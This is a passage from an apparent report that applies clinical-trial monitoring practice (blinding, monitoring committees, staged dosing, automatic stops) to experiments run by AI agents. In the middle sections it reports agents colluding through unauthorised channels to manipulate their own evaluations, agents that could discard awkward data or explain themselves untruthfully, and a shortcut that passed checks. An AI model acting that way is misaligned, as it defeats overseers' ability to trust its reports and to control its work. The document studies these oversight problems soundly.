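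Not knowing the results also leaves the sponsor free to act. If another company's trial reveals a danger in a similar drug, a sponsor that hasn't seen its own results can change the protocol without anyone suspecting it of rescuing a failing trial. The DMC would raise that suspicion if it proposed the change, so the FDA wants the proposal to come from the sponsor or the steering committee.

The LIGHT trial, which tested whether a weight-loss drug harmed the heart, ended after its sponsor, Orexigen, broke this secrecy. About 8,900 patients received either a placebo or the drug, a combination of naltrexone and bupropion. The trial was to continue until 378 of them had had a heart attack or stroke or died from cardiovascular disease. An interim analysis after about a quarter of these events was meant only to check whether the drug could be doubling the risk. If it ruled that out, the FDA could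 approve the drug while the trial continued in confidence.

The FDA approved the drug in 2014. In March 2015, Orexigen published the interim result in a securities filing about a patent. There had been 35 heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths on the drug and 59 on placebo, a hazard ratio of 0.59. The hazard ratio is the rate of events in the treated group at any given time divided by the rate in the control group. The drug appeared to prevent two fifths of these events.

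Steven Nissen, the cardiologist who led the trial, and his colleagues described what followed in *JAMA* in 2016. By the halfway point, there had been 90 events on the drug and 102 on placebo, and the hazard ratio had risen to 0.88. Subtracting the earlier counts leaves 55 events on the drug and 43 on placebo, a reversal of the early result. After Orexigen released that early result, the trial's academic leaders recommended ending the trial, and the company agreed. Nissen and his colleagues concluded that the drug's effect on the heart remained uncertain.

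The early result was not strong evidence. Its z-value was about 2.5, whereas the spending function that approximates O'Brien and Fleming's boundary requires about 4.3 after a quarter of the events. A committee that kept the result confidential could have seen it weaken as more data came in. Once the result was public, patients who suspected they were on placebo had a reason to leave the trial and get the drug from a pharmacy.

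Confidentiality can also be abused, because a sponsor who controls the announcement can choose which data to include. On 22 March 2021, AstraZeneca reported that its COVID-19 vaccine had prevented 79% of symptomatic cases in a trial of about 32,000 people, mostly in the United States. It based this figure on 141 cases recorded up to 17 February. The monitoring board, which had seen later data that put the figure between 69% and 74%, wrote to the company and to US health agencies, objecting that the announced figure was outdated and potentially misleading.

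The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, a US agency that supported the trial, made the board's concern public within a day. On 25 March, AstraZeneca published an updated figure of 76%, based on 190 cases. The correction was small and the vaccine clearly worked, so the main damage was to public trust. The board could object only because it held the data itself, and the public learned of the objection because the agency was willing to publish it. Readers of the company's announcement alone could not have known that the later cases existed.

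### Agents reverse the arrangement

In a clinical trial, reviewers see how the treatments compare, while the people running the trial do not. When an AI agent runs the experiment, these roles are usually reversed. AutoDNA's planner needed to know the yield in order to raise it, and an agent that designs web pages needs to know how its last page performed. The person responsible for the agent may see only a summary written by the agent.

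This gives the agent opportunities that blinding takes away from investigators, such as discarding an awkward measurement or collecting more data when a result is close. It also leaves the reviewer in the same position as a reader of AstraZeneca's announcement. For example, a reviewer who saw only the misleading raw counts from the second round of Google's myoglobin screen would have had no reason to object to more of the same designs.

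Asking the agent to explain itself is a poor substitute for examining the data. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) note in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that a language model will give a plausible account of its reasoning that may not be true. Even an honest explanation can be wrong, as when the VERID agent blamed poor mixing.

Designers can restore part of the old arrangement. Software can withhold the comparison from the agent during a confirmatory test, when it has nothing left to choose. Someone else can also judge the individual outcomes. The FDA expects the committee that classifies heart attacks not to know who received the drug, even in trials where the doctors and patients do know. In the chemistry campaign described earlier, the agent decided that two wells had failed while knowing what was in them. A separate program could have made that judgment from files without the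 name of the oxidant. (Designers can also hide some safety measures from the agent, which a later section covers.)

### What access to the raw data requires

For the shop's checkout experiment, the flag service and the payment provider would send their records straight to storage that the agent can't change. The records would list every exclusion, restart and abandoned version, and the page assigned to each visitor, including those who left without buying. A program that the reviewers wrote or checked would then recalculate the results from scratch.

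Suppose the agent reports that purchases rose from 5.0% to 5.5%, and the records contain 32,000 visitors to the old page but only 31,200 to the new one. If software assigned visitors to the two pages with equal probability, chance alone would produce a gap that large in about one experiment in 700. Some of the new page's visitors are probably missing from the records, perhaps because the page crashed before recording them. Leaving them out would make the new page look better than it was, and nobody could detect this from the two percentages.

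Reviewers also need to be able to run new analyses of the data without the agent finding out, as a DMC can without telling the sponsor. An agent that sees their queries could learn which measures they check and neglect the rest.

In a laboratory, reviewers need some of the sample material as well as the data files, so that they can have it measured again. An instrument can produce a clean record of the wrong sample, and the files alone may not reveal the mistake. Remeasuring is harder when the measurement destroys the sample, as it does in PACE-SIMS, and the plan would have to reserve some untouched spots for the reviewers.

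Better access helps only if reviewers use it. Reed and colleagues warn that people who approve an AI system's suggestions may stop exercising their own judgment. A reviewer who has to approve dozens of experiments a day will probably rely on the summary, however complete the records are.

### Four possible reviewers

The people who deploy an agent can review its experiments themselves, give the job to a separate team in the same company, bring in an outside body, or use another AI model.

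| Reviewer | Stake and prior views | Access to the data | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's operator | Set the goal and wants to reach it | Can have everything, but often reads the summary | Knows the experiment best |
| A separate team | Shares the company's interests but not the project's target | Can have everything, with few secrecy problems | Good if the team includes a statistician |
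| An outside body | Least stake, unless it depends on the company for money or access | Whatever the company or the law allows | Scarce for the newest systems |
| Another AI model | Owns no shares, but may favour work like its own | Can read every record | Uneven, though people can test it |

Operators are essential for spotting practical mistakes, but they have a stake in the result, like an investigator who wants the trial to work. When the researcher in the chemistry campaign wanted a larger budget, someone without such a stake would have been better placed to decide.

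A separate team costs little more and removes much of this problem. Medicine's counterpart is the internal DMC, which does the same work from inside the sponsor's organization, and CTTI thinks many of its recommendations may apply there too. One is particularly useful for companies that run agents. The reviewers should send their advice to leaders with the authority to act on it, not to the people running the experiment. A team like this is probably enough for a new checkout page.

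Review by an internal team is less convincing when the company itself would lose a great deal from stopping the experiment, because the team can resist a product manager more easily than its own chief executive. Experiments that could seriously injure people, or that a company's future depends on, therefore need an outside reviewer.

### AI models as reviewers

An AI model can read every log entry within minutes after it appears, which no committee could do. Companies already use models in this way, and the AWS agent also validates its own changes. The AI company Anthropic assesses the dangers of its own models in its *Risk Report* (2026), which has a section titled "Claude's review of this risk assessment". Claude is Anthropic's model, so it was reviewing its own developer's case that it is safe.

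The chief danger is that the reviewer will make the same mistakes as the agent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

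Adding reviewers helps much less when they make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three AI reviewers misses 10% of harmful experiments. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.1% of harmful experiments will get past all three. But if half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot they all share, about 5% will. Adding more reviewers with the same blind spot wouldn't bring the figure below 5%.

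Models may also grade similar models' work too generously. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. They also found that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models improve.

Some of this favouritism is deserved, since a good model may prefer its own answer because it is right. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tried to separate deserved from undeserved preference, using mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks with answers that could be checked. Much of the stronger models' preference for their own answers was justified. When they were wrong, however, they were more inclined than weaker models to prefer their own wrong answers.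 Having the judge reason at length before deciding reduced the problem. Epoch AI (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, still found that recent models preferred their own output to better work by people.

None of these experiments tested models as reviewers of experiments on live systems, so it is unknown how often a model would miss a harmful experiment. A company could estimate this by planting faults in old experiment records and counting how many the model finds.

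In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) suggests choosing AI reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and recording each one's opinion before it sees the others'. Both precautions take little effort, and the second prevents one reviewer's mistake from spreading to the rest. But the results of Kim and colleagues suggest that models from different companies will still share many errors.

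Agents that are meant to work separately may also make contact with each other. Törnberg describes an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal security tests were supposed to work in isolation but found an unauthorized way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and organized efforts to manipulate their own evaluations. An AI reviewer should therefore receive data from the instruments or the flag service and have no other contact with the agent it reviews.

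The sensible use of an AI reviewer is lopsided. Its objection can pause an experiment, but its approval should not count as independent review.

### Outside evaluators at AI companies

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best recent evidence on what outsiders can achieve. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the company's arguments that its models posed little risk of catastrophe, which is a different task from watching an experiment as it runs. But METR had more access in some reviews than in others, so its work shows how much a verdict can depend on the reviewer's access.

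In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that one section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then published an updated review that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report. Outside criticism can therefore lead a company to revise its case even when the critic cannot require it to.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined part of the August report for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version, and the company could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it, though it removed nothing. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because of its models' limited capabilities rather than its safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment",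 in which a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The terms changed in October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. It also said that evaluators need expertise and independence, among other things, and shouldn't own shares in the company. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that the company can't veto what they publish.

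On 5 November, METR published two studies based on wider access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the public and private versions of Anthropic's report differed on this point. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ..." In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. The public sentence may have been true, but it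 hid how close the estimate was to two, and an agent's summary could hide a result in much the same way.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. METR was still free to state its main conclusions about risk, to say that Anthropic had removed material, and to say whether its findings depended on that material.

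### Who can take the access away?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a company could not audit it. He adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given METR.

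Social ties like these are common among qualified reviewers, because few people understand these systems without having worked near the companies that build them. METR disclosed the ties, as CTTI would ask a committee member to do, but the rules for a DMC would probably exclude anyone close to the people running the experiment. METR's limited authority is a stronger concern. A sponsor can also overrule its DMC, but a regulator then hears both sides and can step in. METR has no regulator behind it and can do little more than publish.

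Companies can also deliver less than they voluntarily promised. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September 2026 to match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements that OpenAI signed with four outside assessors on 16 November but argues that they fall short of that pledge.

A law could prevent a company from withdrawing access whenever it liked. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would place evaluators inside the leading AI laboratories, require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. When he called for embedded evaluators in September, he compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes station in banks. The comparison fits the November plan better,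 because a bank supervisor works for an authority that can impose penalties.

Illinois has legislated a weaker form of outside review. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first law in any US state to require annual independent audits of large developers of advanced AI, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028. An annual audit is more like an inspection of a hospital's trial records than monitoring by a DMC. It may reveal that a company's reviews are a formality, but it will come too late to stop a two-week experiment. The law also applies to developers of powerful models, not to every shop or laboratory that uses one.

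### Cost, secrecy and scarce expertise

A committee of experts for every experiment would cost more than most agents' experiments are worth. But review doesn't have to be organized one experiment at a time. Some drug companies use a single DMC for a whole series of trials, and a standing team could likewise approve the data access, analysis program and halting rules for all of a shop's checkout experiments. It would then examine only those that raised an alarm, plus a random sample of the rest. (How often a committee can realistically meet is a matter for the next section.)

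Companies have a stronger objection to outside review when they cite secrecy. Anthropic says that some of its safety information could help malicious users or is commercially sensitive. Reviewers can sign confidentiality agreements, as DMC members do. But a trial's interim results are kept secret so that the trial can finish, and can be released afterwards, while a company may want to keep its trade secrets permanently.

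METR had the right to disclose that evidence was missing, which is a useful minimum. Such a disclosure warns readers but doesn't let them check the conclusion. A regulator that could demand the removed evidence, as the FDA can demand a committee's records, would provide a second check without making the evidence public.

Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) argues that giving trusted experts private access to the evidence is not enough. There are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control, so she worries that talk of verifying and auditing companies' claims is premature. An auditor needs a standard, and researchers can't develop one if they have to take the evaluators' judgment on trust. Her argument applies most strongly to advanced AI models. A statistician can check a shop's purchase figures with decades-old methods, so that evidence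 can stay private without much loss.

Expertise is similarly uneven. Many statisticians could review a website experiment, and chemists can review a chemistry campaign if they have time to learn what the agent can do. For the newest AI systems, only a few outsiders are competent to review, and they can't watch every laboratory.

Medicine has a shortage too, and CTTI says the pool of people qualified for DMCs is too small to rely on learning by doing alone. It recommends courses, published case studies and a place on each committee for at least one newcomer, who attends the closed sessions and learns from the experienced members. AI companies could give trainee evaluators a similar place. They would also have to let those evaluators publish accounts of experiments that went wrong, because there are few such cases to study so far.

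## When harm arrives faster than review

Even a competent reviewer with all the data can prevent only the harm that hasn't happened yet. Trial monitoring therefore depends on the fifth assumption listed at the start, that review comes before most of the harm. The heart-rhythm trial barely met this condition. In the spring of 1989, about six weeks after learning which patients were on the drugs, its board recommended dropping two of them. Averaged over the whole trial, those two drugs had caused roughly one extra sudden death or cardiac arrest a month, so the six weeks probably led to a few deaths rather than dozens. In the same time, an agent that changes 200 customer accounts a minute would change 12 million.

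Review works only if the time to notice a harm, decide what to do and act is shorter than the time in which serious harm builds up. While an experiment continues at a steady pace, the expected number of units harmed before it stops is

harmed = r × p × (T<sub>appear</sub> + T<sub>notice</sub> + T<sub>decide</sub> + T<sub>act</sub>)

where r is the number of units exposed per minute, p is the share of them that the intervention harms, and the four times, also in minutes, are the delays between an exposure and the stop. If the intervention itself can't be made safer, the experimenter has to shorten the delays or expose fewer units while they last.

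For trials too short for a monitoring committee to be of much use, the FDA suggests two remedies. One is to pause before each dose increase, which stops new exposures until the committee has met. The other is to use an independent monitor, who can respond faster than a committee.

### Six volunteers in one morning

On 13 March 2006, six healthy young men in London received TGN1412, an antibody that its developer, TeGenero, hoped would treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. Two other volunteers received a placebo. This was the drug's first trial in people. It had a detailed protocol and the British regulator's approval, and the dose was about 500 times smaller than one that had seemed safe in animals.

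Staff gave the infusions about ten minutes apart, so the last began some 70 minutes after the first. The doctors who treated the men reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that all six had a violent immune reaction within 90 minutes of their infusions and were critically ill within 16 hours. All survived, but *Living in LALA land?*, a 2024 review of antibody research, notes that some were permanently injured.

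The first symptoms appeared after about an hour, and by then the staff had dosed nearly everyone. Waiting two hours after dosing the first man could have spared the other five, and would have delayed the trial by part of a morning.

The FDA's suggested pause before a dose increase would not have helped in TeGenero's trial. The company already planned to give higher doses only to later groups, and the disaster happened in the first group, at the lowest dose.

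Researchers later found reasons why the animal tests had misled them. *TGN1412*, a review of the case, points out that monkeys given the drug had released small amounts of cytokines, the signalling proteins that made the men so ill, and that this should have prompted more caution. Monkeys also differ slightly from people in the molecule the antibody binds to. These explanations are useful for testing similar antibodies, but an experimenter can't count on having the right explanation beforehand. A longer interval between one volunteer's dose and the next would have protected most of them even though the prediction was wrong.

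The British government appointed an expert group under Gordon Duff, chair of the country's Commission on Human Medicines. According to Pharmafile's *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials*, the group's interim report advised giving the first dose in high-risk trials to one person, then waiting long enough for a reaction to develop before dosing anyone else. The Royal Society also called for a smaller test dose before the actual dose, with suitable intervals between each person's doses and between people. The group's final report also recommended better information sharing and access to independent experts for regulators, according to PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials* (2006). *Living in LALA land?* reports that the recommendations had a considerable effect on later first-in-human trials.

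Dosing one person first is the smallest form of staged exposure, and a test dose applies the same idea to the amount of drug. Staged exposure limits the damage from a bad intervention only if each stage is small enough for its harm to be tolerable and the wait after each stage is longer than the harm takes to appear. The TGN1412 trial dosed its volunteers one at a time, but this failed to limit the damage because the doses were ten minutes apart and the harm took an hour to appear.

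### Ramp-up and shut-down by machine

*Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* (Kohavi, Tang and colleagues, 2020) describes how Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft automated both the staging and stopping of experiments. A new experiment started with a small percentage of users in a single data centre. Software compiled a scorecard about every 15 minutes, and the first readings on critical measures often arrived within minutes. If certain measures worsened beyond a set limit, the platform ended the experiment automatically. If no important measure had worsened after several hours, the platform extended the change to more users in more data centres.

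The companies started with daily scorecards but found them too slow, because a bug could hurt too many users in a day. Faster scorecards could detect severe damage, which let the platform stop a harmful experiment within minutes. They contained too little data to show whether a change achieved its purpose, so the platform could still wait, usually one or two weeks, before declaring an experiment a success.

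Current systems, such as the AWS flag service and Netflix's canary tests described earlier, work much the same way. The main change since 2020 is who designs the experiments. Kohavi and colleagues wrote that once a company had a good platform, the remaining limit was how fast its staff could think of ideas and code them. An agent can do both, so engineers who once had days between experiments to notice a problem may now have minutes. The automatic checks therefore have to catch problems that a person might previously have found.

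On a site with 100 million monthly users, even a first stage of 1% could eventually reach a million people. If an intervention might do serious damage, the plan should therefore limit the first stage to a fixed number of units rather than a percentage, and the software should enforce a wait before the next stage.

### An agent that changes 200 accounts a minute

Suppose an agent tests new security settings on 200 customer accounts a minute, and the settings lock out 2% of customers. The agent then harms four customers a minute. The table assumes that a lockout is visible immediately and that the agent starts just after the latest review.

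| Arrangement | Accounts changed before the stop | Customers locked out, on average |
|---|---|---|
| A committee meets once a week | 2,016,000 | 40,320 |
| Someone checks the results once a day | 288,000 | 5,760 |
| An engineer responds to an alarm after 30 minutes | 6,000 | 120 |
| Software stops the agent after 15 minutes | 3,000 | 60 |
| Software stops the agent after five minutes | 1,000 | 20 |
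| The agent changes 50 accounts and must wait for the results | 50 | 1 |

Making the committee more expert or independent would not make up for its meeting only once a week. Even an engineer on call around the clock allows six times as much harm as the five-minute automatic stop.

The last row is a little too optimistic, because the first stage may not reveal the fault. The chance that none of the 50 customers is locked out is 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 36%. In that case, the agent would move on to a larger stage. If that stage has 500 accounts, about ten customers will be locked out, and the fault is almost certain to show. On average, the plan harms 1 + 0.36 × 10, or between four and five, customers. This is still far fewer than under the automatic stop alone.

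Fifty good results are therefore weak evidence of safety, because they are compatible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with a true rate of harm as high as 5.8%. The agent would need a first stage of 149 accounts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one lockout, and that stage would lock out three customers on average. Each stage should be small enough that the experimenter could accept the harm if the intervention turns out to be bad, and the next stage shouldn't be sized on the assumption that the previous one proved the intervention safe.

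The fault is harder to detect if some customers get locked out even without it. With a normal lockout rate of 1%, a rule that stops the agent at the first lockout among 50 accounts would halt 39% of harmless changes, so the engineers need to compare the new settings with the old ones. The running bet described in the section on stopping boundaries takes just over 225 results on average to detect a rise from 1% to 3%. This agent would produce that many in just over a minute, so the test adds hardly any delay for a fast service.

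A delay before the harm becomes visible matters much more. If customers notice they are locked out only when they next log in, an hour later on average, an agent that doesn't pause will have changed 12,000 accounts and locked out 240 customers before a typical victim notices. A five-minute alarm can't make the evidence appear any sooner. An agent that changes 50 accounts and then waits several hours still harms only about one customer in the first stage. Waiting slows the work, but three stages with a four-hour wait after each would still finish within a day.

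### Harm that appears late or goes unmeasured

Experimenters need some idea of how long a harm takes to appear before they can choose a long enough wait. In January 2016, a trial in Rennes, France, tested BIA 10-2474, a drug that acts on the body's own cannabis-like chemicals. Eighty-four healthy volunteers had already taken single doses, or smaller daily doses for ten days, without severe ill effects. Six more then began taking 50 milligrams a day. On the fifth day, one became ill and went to hospital in the evening. The other five took their next dose the following morning, before anyone had stopped the trial. The first man died, and several of the others developed neurological symptoms.

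The trial had raised the dose in stages, and each earlier stage had looked safe. Dosing one person first and waiting a day might have been enough for TGN1412, but at the 50-milligram dose in this trial the danger took five days to appear. The response was also too slow once the first man was in hospital. His illness was the warning that staged exposure is meant to provide, but such a warning protects the other participants only if someone can halt the next dose overnight.

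Kohavi and colleagues describe two ways to deal with slow effects in online experiments. The first is to use an early indicator of the later outcome. For example, if a service offers a free 30-day trial, customers' use in the first few days may predict whether they will pay. The second is a holdout, a group of users who keep the old version after everyone else has received the new one, so the company can compare the groups months later.

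An early indicator can improve while the outcome that matters gets worse, as happened with the suppressed heartbeats in the heart-rhythm trial. A holdout is more reliable because it measures the outcome itself, and it is useful for learning and repair, but most users have already been exposed by the time it reveals a harm. If a late harm could be severe, the experimenter has to keep the early stages small until the slowest plausible harm has had time to appear, even if that takes months.

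A small first stage may also miss the people at risk. Kohavi and colleagues mention faults that affect only one version of a web browser. If 1% of customers use that version, a random group of 50 has a 60% chance of including none of them. A known vulnerable group therefore needs a separate test, like the screen-reader test of the shop's checkout page.

Staging by number also works only if harm to one unit doesn't spread to others. A change to one customer's account might corrupt a database that all customers share, and a laboratory agent that contaminates a bottle of shared reagent could spoil every experiment that uses it. In such cases the first stage needs its own copy of the shared resource, because an agent limited to 50 accounts could otherwise still harm customers outside that group.

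Responding faster does not help with a harm that nobody measures. An agent that rewrites a bank's overdraft warnings could make them shorter and more pleasant to read while leading some customers into debt. Clicks and software errors would look normal throughout the ramp-up, and the platform would extend the change to more customers on schedule. Someone has to check for such effects separately, for instance by looking at the account balances of a sample of customers or asking them what they understood.

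### Can a person watch the agent instead?

Many agent products rely on the user to watch the work and press a button if something goes wrong. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that this often gives the user responsibility without the means to carry it out. Their report for Data & Society, a research institute, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents do ordinary research tasks.

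The laboratory's own team runs the agents under set conditions and examines the results and logs afterwards, rather than watching the agents continuously. The fieldwork is therefore only indirect evidence about live supervision, and it doesn't measure how often a person watching an agent would miss a fault. But it shows that some faults are hard to find even without time pressure.

In one task, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then combine the averages, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted range and would have looked fine to a person watching the results arrive. The team discovered the shortcut only by checking how the agent had reached its answer.

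The amount of text reviewers must read is another obstacle. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, containing 7,230 words, to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Reading that log at 240 words a minute would take half an hour. The agent in the account example would lock out another 120 customers in that time.

Passi and Singh recommend that developers show people the few signs they need to act on instead of a scrolling log. The laboratory's lead researcher gave an example from a task about how flies walk. A walking fly alternates its left and right legs, so their lines on a graph should rise and fall in turn. If they don't, a researcher can see at a glance that something is wrong with the data. The graph would not reveal every error, though. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that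 confuses them can attach every label to the wrong video frame while the graph still looks plausible.

Better agents may make live supervision harder in one respect. Passi and Singh point out that people become complacent when a system is nearly always right, so they are less likely to notice the rare failure. A person who sees one serious fault in a thousand runs also gets little practice at recognizing such faults.

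Requiring the agent to ask permission before an important step removes the time pressure, because no further harm builds up while the person thinks. But the person may still approve the step without thinking. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of the agent's permission requests. In a separate study that year, the company found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%.

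Most of the requests may have been harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often than new ones, which suggests that some had moved from approving each step to stepping in when something looked wrong. To find out whether approval works as a safeguard, a company would have to insert a few harmful requests and count how many its users refuse. Until it does, it shouldn't treat a permission button as equivalent to an automatic stop.

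People can contribute more before an experiment and between its stages. Beforehand, they can decide how many units the first stage may include, how long the agent must wait afterward, and which measures will stop it. They can then review the results during the wait. This is easy in a laboratory with ten-day rounds, but when an agent acts on a live service every few seconds, software has to pause it before a person can review anything.

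### The FDA's real-time trials

In medicine, the FDA is also trying to shorten the delay between an event and its review. On 28 April 2026, it announced two trials that would report selected results to it as they occurred. AstraZeneca is running one in patients with mantle cell lymphoma, a blood cancer, and Amgen is running the other in patients with small cell lung cancer. Normally, hospitals send their data to the sponsor, which analyses them and later submits them to the agency. Marty Makary, the FDA's commissioner at the time, said important signals could take years to reach the agency.

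The FDA agrees with each sponsor beforehand on which outcomes and safety signals to share, and a company called Paradigm Health transmits those rather than the whole trial database. According to Makary, the agency's reviewers can see immediately, for example, that a patient has developed a fever or gone into hospital, or that a radiologist has recorded that a tumour has shrunk (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA announces efforts to advance real-time clinical trials*).

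By the time of the announcement, the FDA had received and checked signals from AstraZeneca's trial, while Amgen was still choosing its hospitals. The agency planned to select participants for a larger pilot in August. *Washington's Clinical Trial Alphabet Soup*, Schell's survey of federal initiatives published on 3 November, still described only the two trials and a request for public comment on the pilot. Schell wrote that real-time reporting had not yet been shown to shorten drug development much.

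The initiative's main purpose is to speed up drug development. Axios' *FDA to use AI to track clinical trials in real time* reports Makary's estimate that 45% of the time between a first-phase trial and an application for approval is "dead time", spent on paperwork and other administration. Detecting harm faster is a secondary aim, but in its request for comments, *AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program* (2026), FDA asks how the pilot should measure the time taken to detect safety signals and the time taken to respond to them. Reporting both times would show whether a trial's review could keep up with harm, and companies that run agents could publish the same figures.

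Janet Woodcock, a former head of the FDA, expects real-time review to be useful only in special circumstances. She told Potter (2026), in *FDA's Real-Time Clinical Trials Initiative Takes Shape*, that thousands of trials are under way and the FDA has only hundreds of reviewers, who have no time for another layer of oversight. She also doubted that reviewers could interpret individual cases in a blinded trial, where they would not know who had received the drug. A monitoring committee can already compare patients who received the drug with those who did not.

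Drug companies are more enthusiastic. Clinical Leader's *The Sponsor Consensus*, a summary of a report by Paradigm Health, finds that all 20 sponsors who commented supported the change. Paradigm has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it also reports that sponsors think real-time review offers less in small first-in-human studies, where doctors already watch the volunteers closely. In the TGN1412 trial, which was a study of that kind, doctors at the bedside saw the reactions as soon as they began. A live feed to the regulator would not have revealed the reactions any sooner, and the volunteers needed a longer gap between one person's dose and the next.

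The FDA has yet to settle how these early looks will affect the trials. Tobolowsky and Valentine, who advise companies in their dealings with the agency, ask in *FDA Announces New Real-Time Clinical Trial Initiative to Expedite Development* (2026) how it could discuss a signal with a sponsor who is supposed to remain blinded. A call from the FDA might itself reveal that something unusual had happened. They also ask whose view would prevail if the FDA and the monitoring board interpreted the same signal differently.

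Constant access also brings back the problem of repeated looks. Tobolowsky and Valentine warn that reviewers who rely on results as they accumulate can get false positives and false negatives. They also note that FDA staff often run their own analyses after a trial ends. If staff did this during a trial and acted on the results, the planned stopping boundary would no longer be valid. Neither the announcement nor the request for comments specifies a statistical method to replace that boundary.

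Data that arrive quickly are also often wrong. A column in Clinical Leader (2026) warned that a miscoded laboratory value or a duplicated report could look like a danger before anyone had checked it, and asked whether the FDA might act on such a signal before verifying it. Late reports caused a similar problem in the heart-rhythm trial. A false alarm only delays a trial that can safely pause, but when patients depend on the treatment, the FDA and the sponsor would have to agree beforehand on how much checking a signal needs before anyone interrupts the trial.

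## Thousands of experiments at once

Janet Woodcock doubted that the FDA's hundreds of reviewers could follow thousands of clinical trials in real time. By 2020, Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft were each running over 20,000 experiments a year, according to Kohavi and colleagues. These counts are approximate, because a change released to 1%, then 5%, then 10% of users can count as one experiment or three. But no company could appoint a committee for each experiment, so the sixth assumption listed at the start, that experiments are few and separate, was failing before agents began to design them.

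The numbers have grown since. In *Evaluating for the long term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report that experts from 15 online platforms agreed at a workshop that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year, most lasting three days to three months. Published figures put Microsoft at about 100,000 a year and Meta at "hundreds of thousands". Meta's advertising business alone runs thousands at the same time, according to two Meta engineers (Lees and Martin Montull, 2025).

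Agents could push these numbers higher. Tomašev and colleagues expect the cost of producing a new idea to approach zero, which would leave testing as the bottleneck. *AgentX* (2026) describes an agent system that changes how the Chinese video app Kuaishou recommends videos. In three weeks, three copies of the system produced 374 ideas. Of these, 106 passed a review, 100 became live experiments and 10 did well enough to release to everyone. At that rate, 35 copies could launch 20,000 experiments a year. Each copy kept about 12 experiments going at once, compared with 1.5 for an engineer.

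Most companies probably don't have AI agents running thousands of experiments at once yet. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) reports that one platform's developers had hoped its agent would invent and judge experiments, but almost half of the requests were just to fetch results.

### False findings

Suppose a company runs 20,000 experiments in a year and 10% of the ideas bring a real benefit. If each test has 80% power, the company will detect 1,600 of its 2,000 good ideas. If the one-sided false positive rate is 5%, it will also declare success for 900 of the 18,000 useless ones, so 36% of its 2,500 declared successes will be wrong. The 10% assumption is realistic for a mature product. Kohavi and colleagues put the failure rate at 80–90% for search engines, and Larsen and colleagues mention fields where it is 90% or higher.

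An agent that analyses its own experiments may have a higher false positive rate. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) lists habits that raise it, including checking results repeatedly and choosing the measure late (both discussed earlier), and switching between statistical methods. If these habits doubled the rate to 10%, there would be 1,800 false successes, or 53% of all declared successes.

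Some of AgentX's ten successes may also be luck. A test at the 5% significance level would pass about five of every 100 useless ideas. AgentX also requires a minimum effect size, which should lower that number, but not necessarily to zero.

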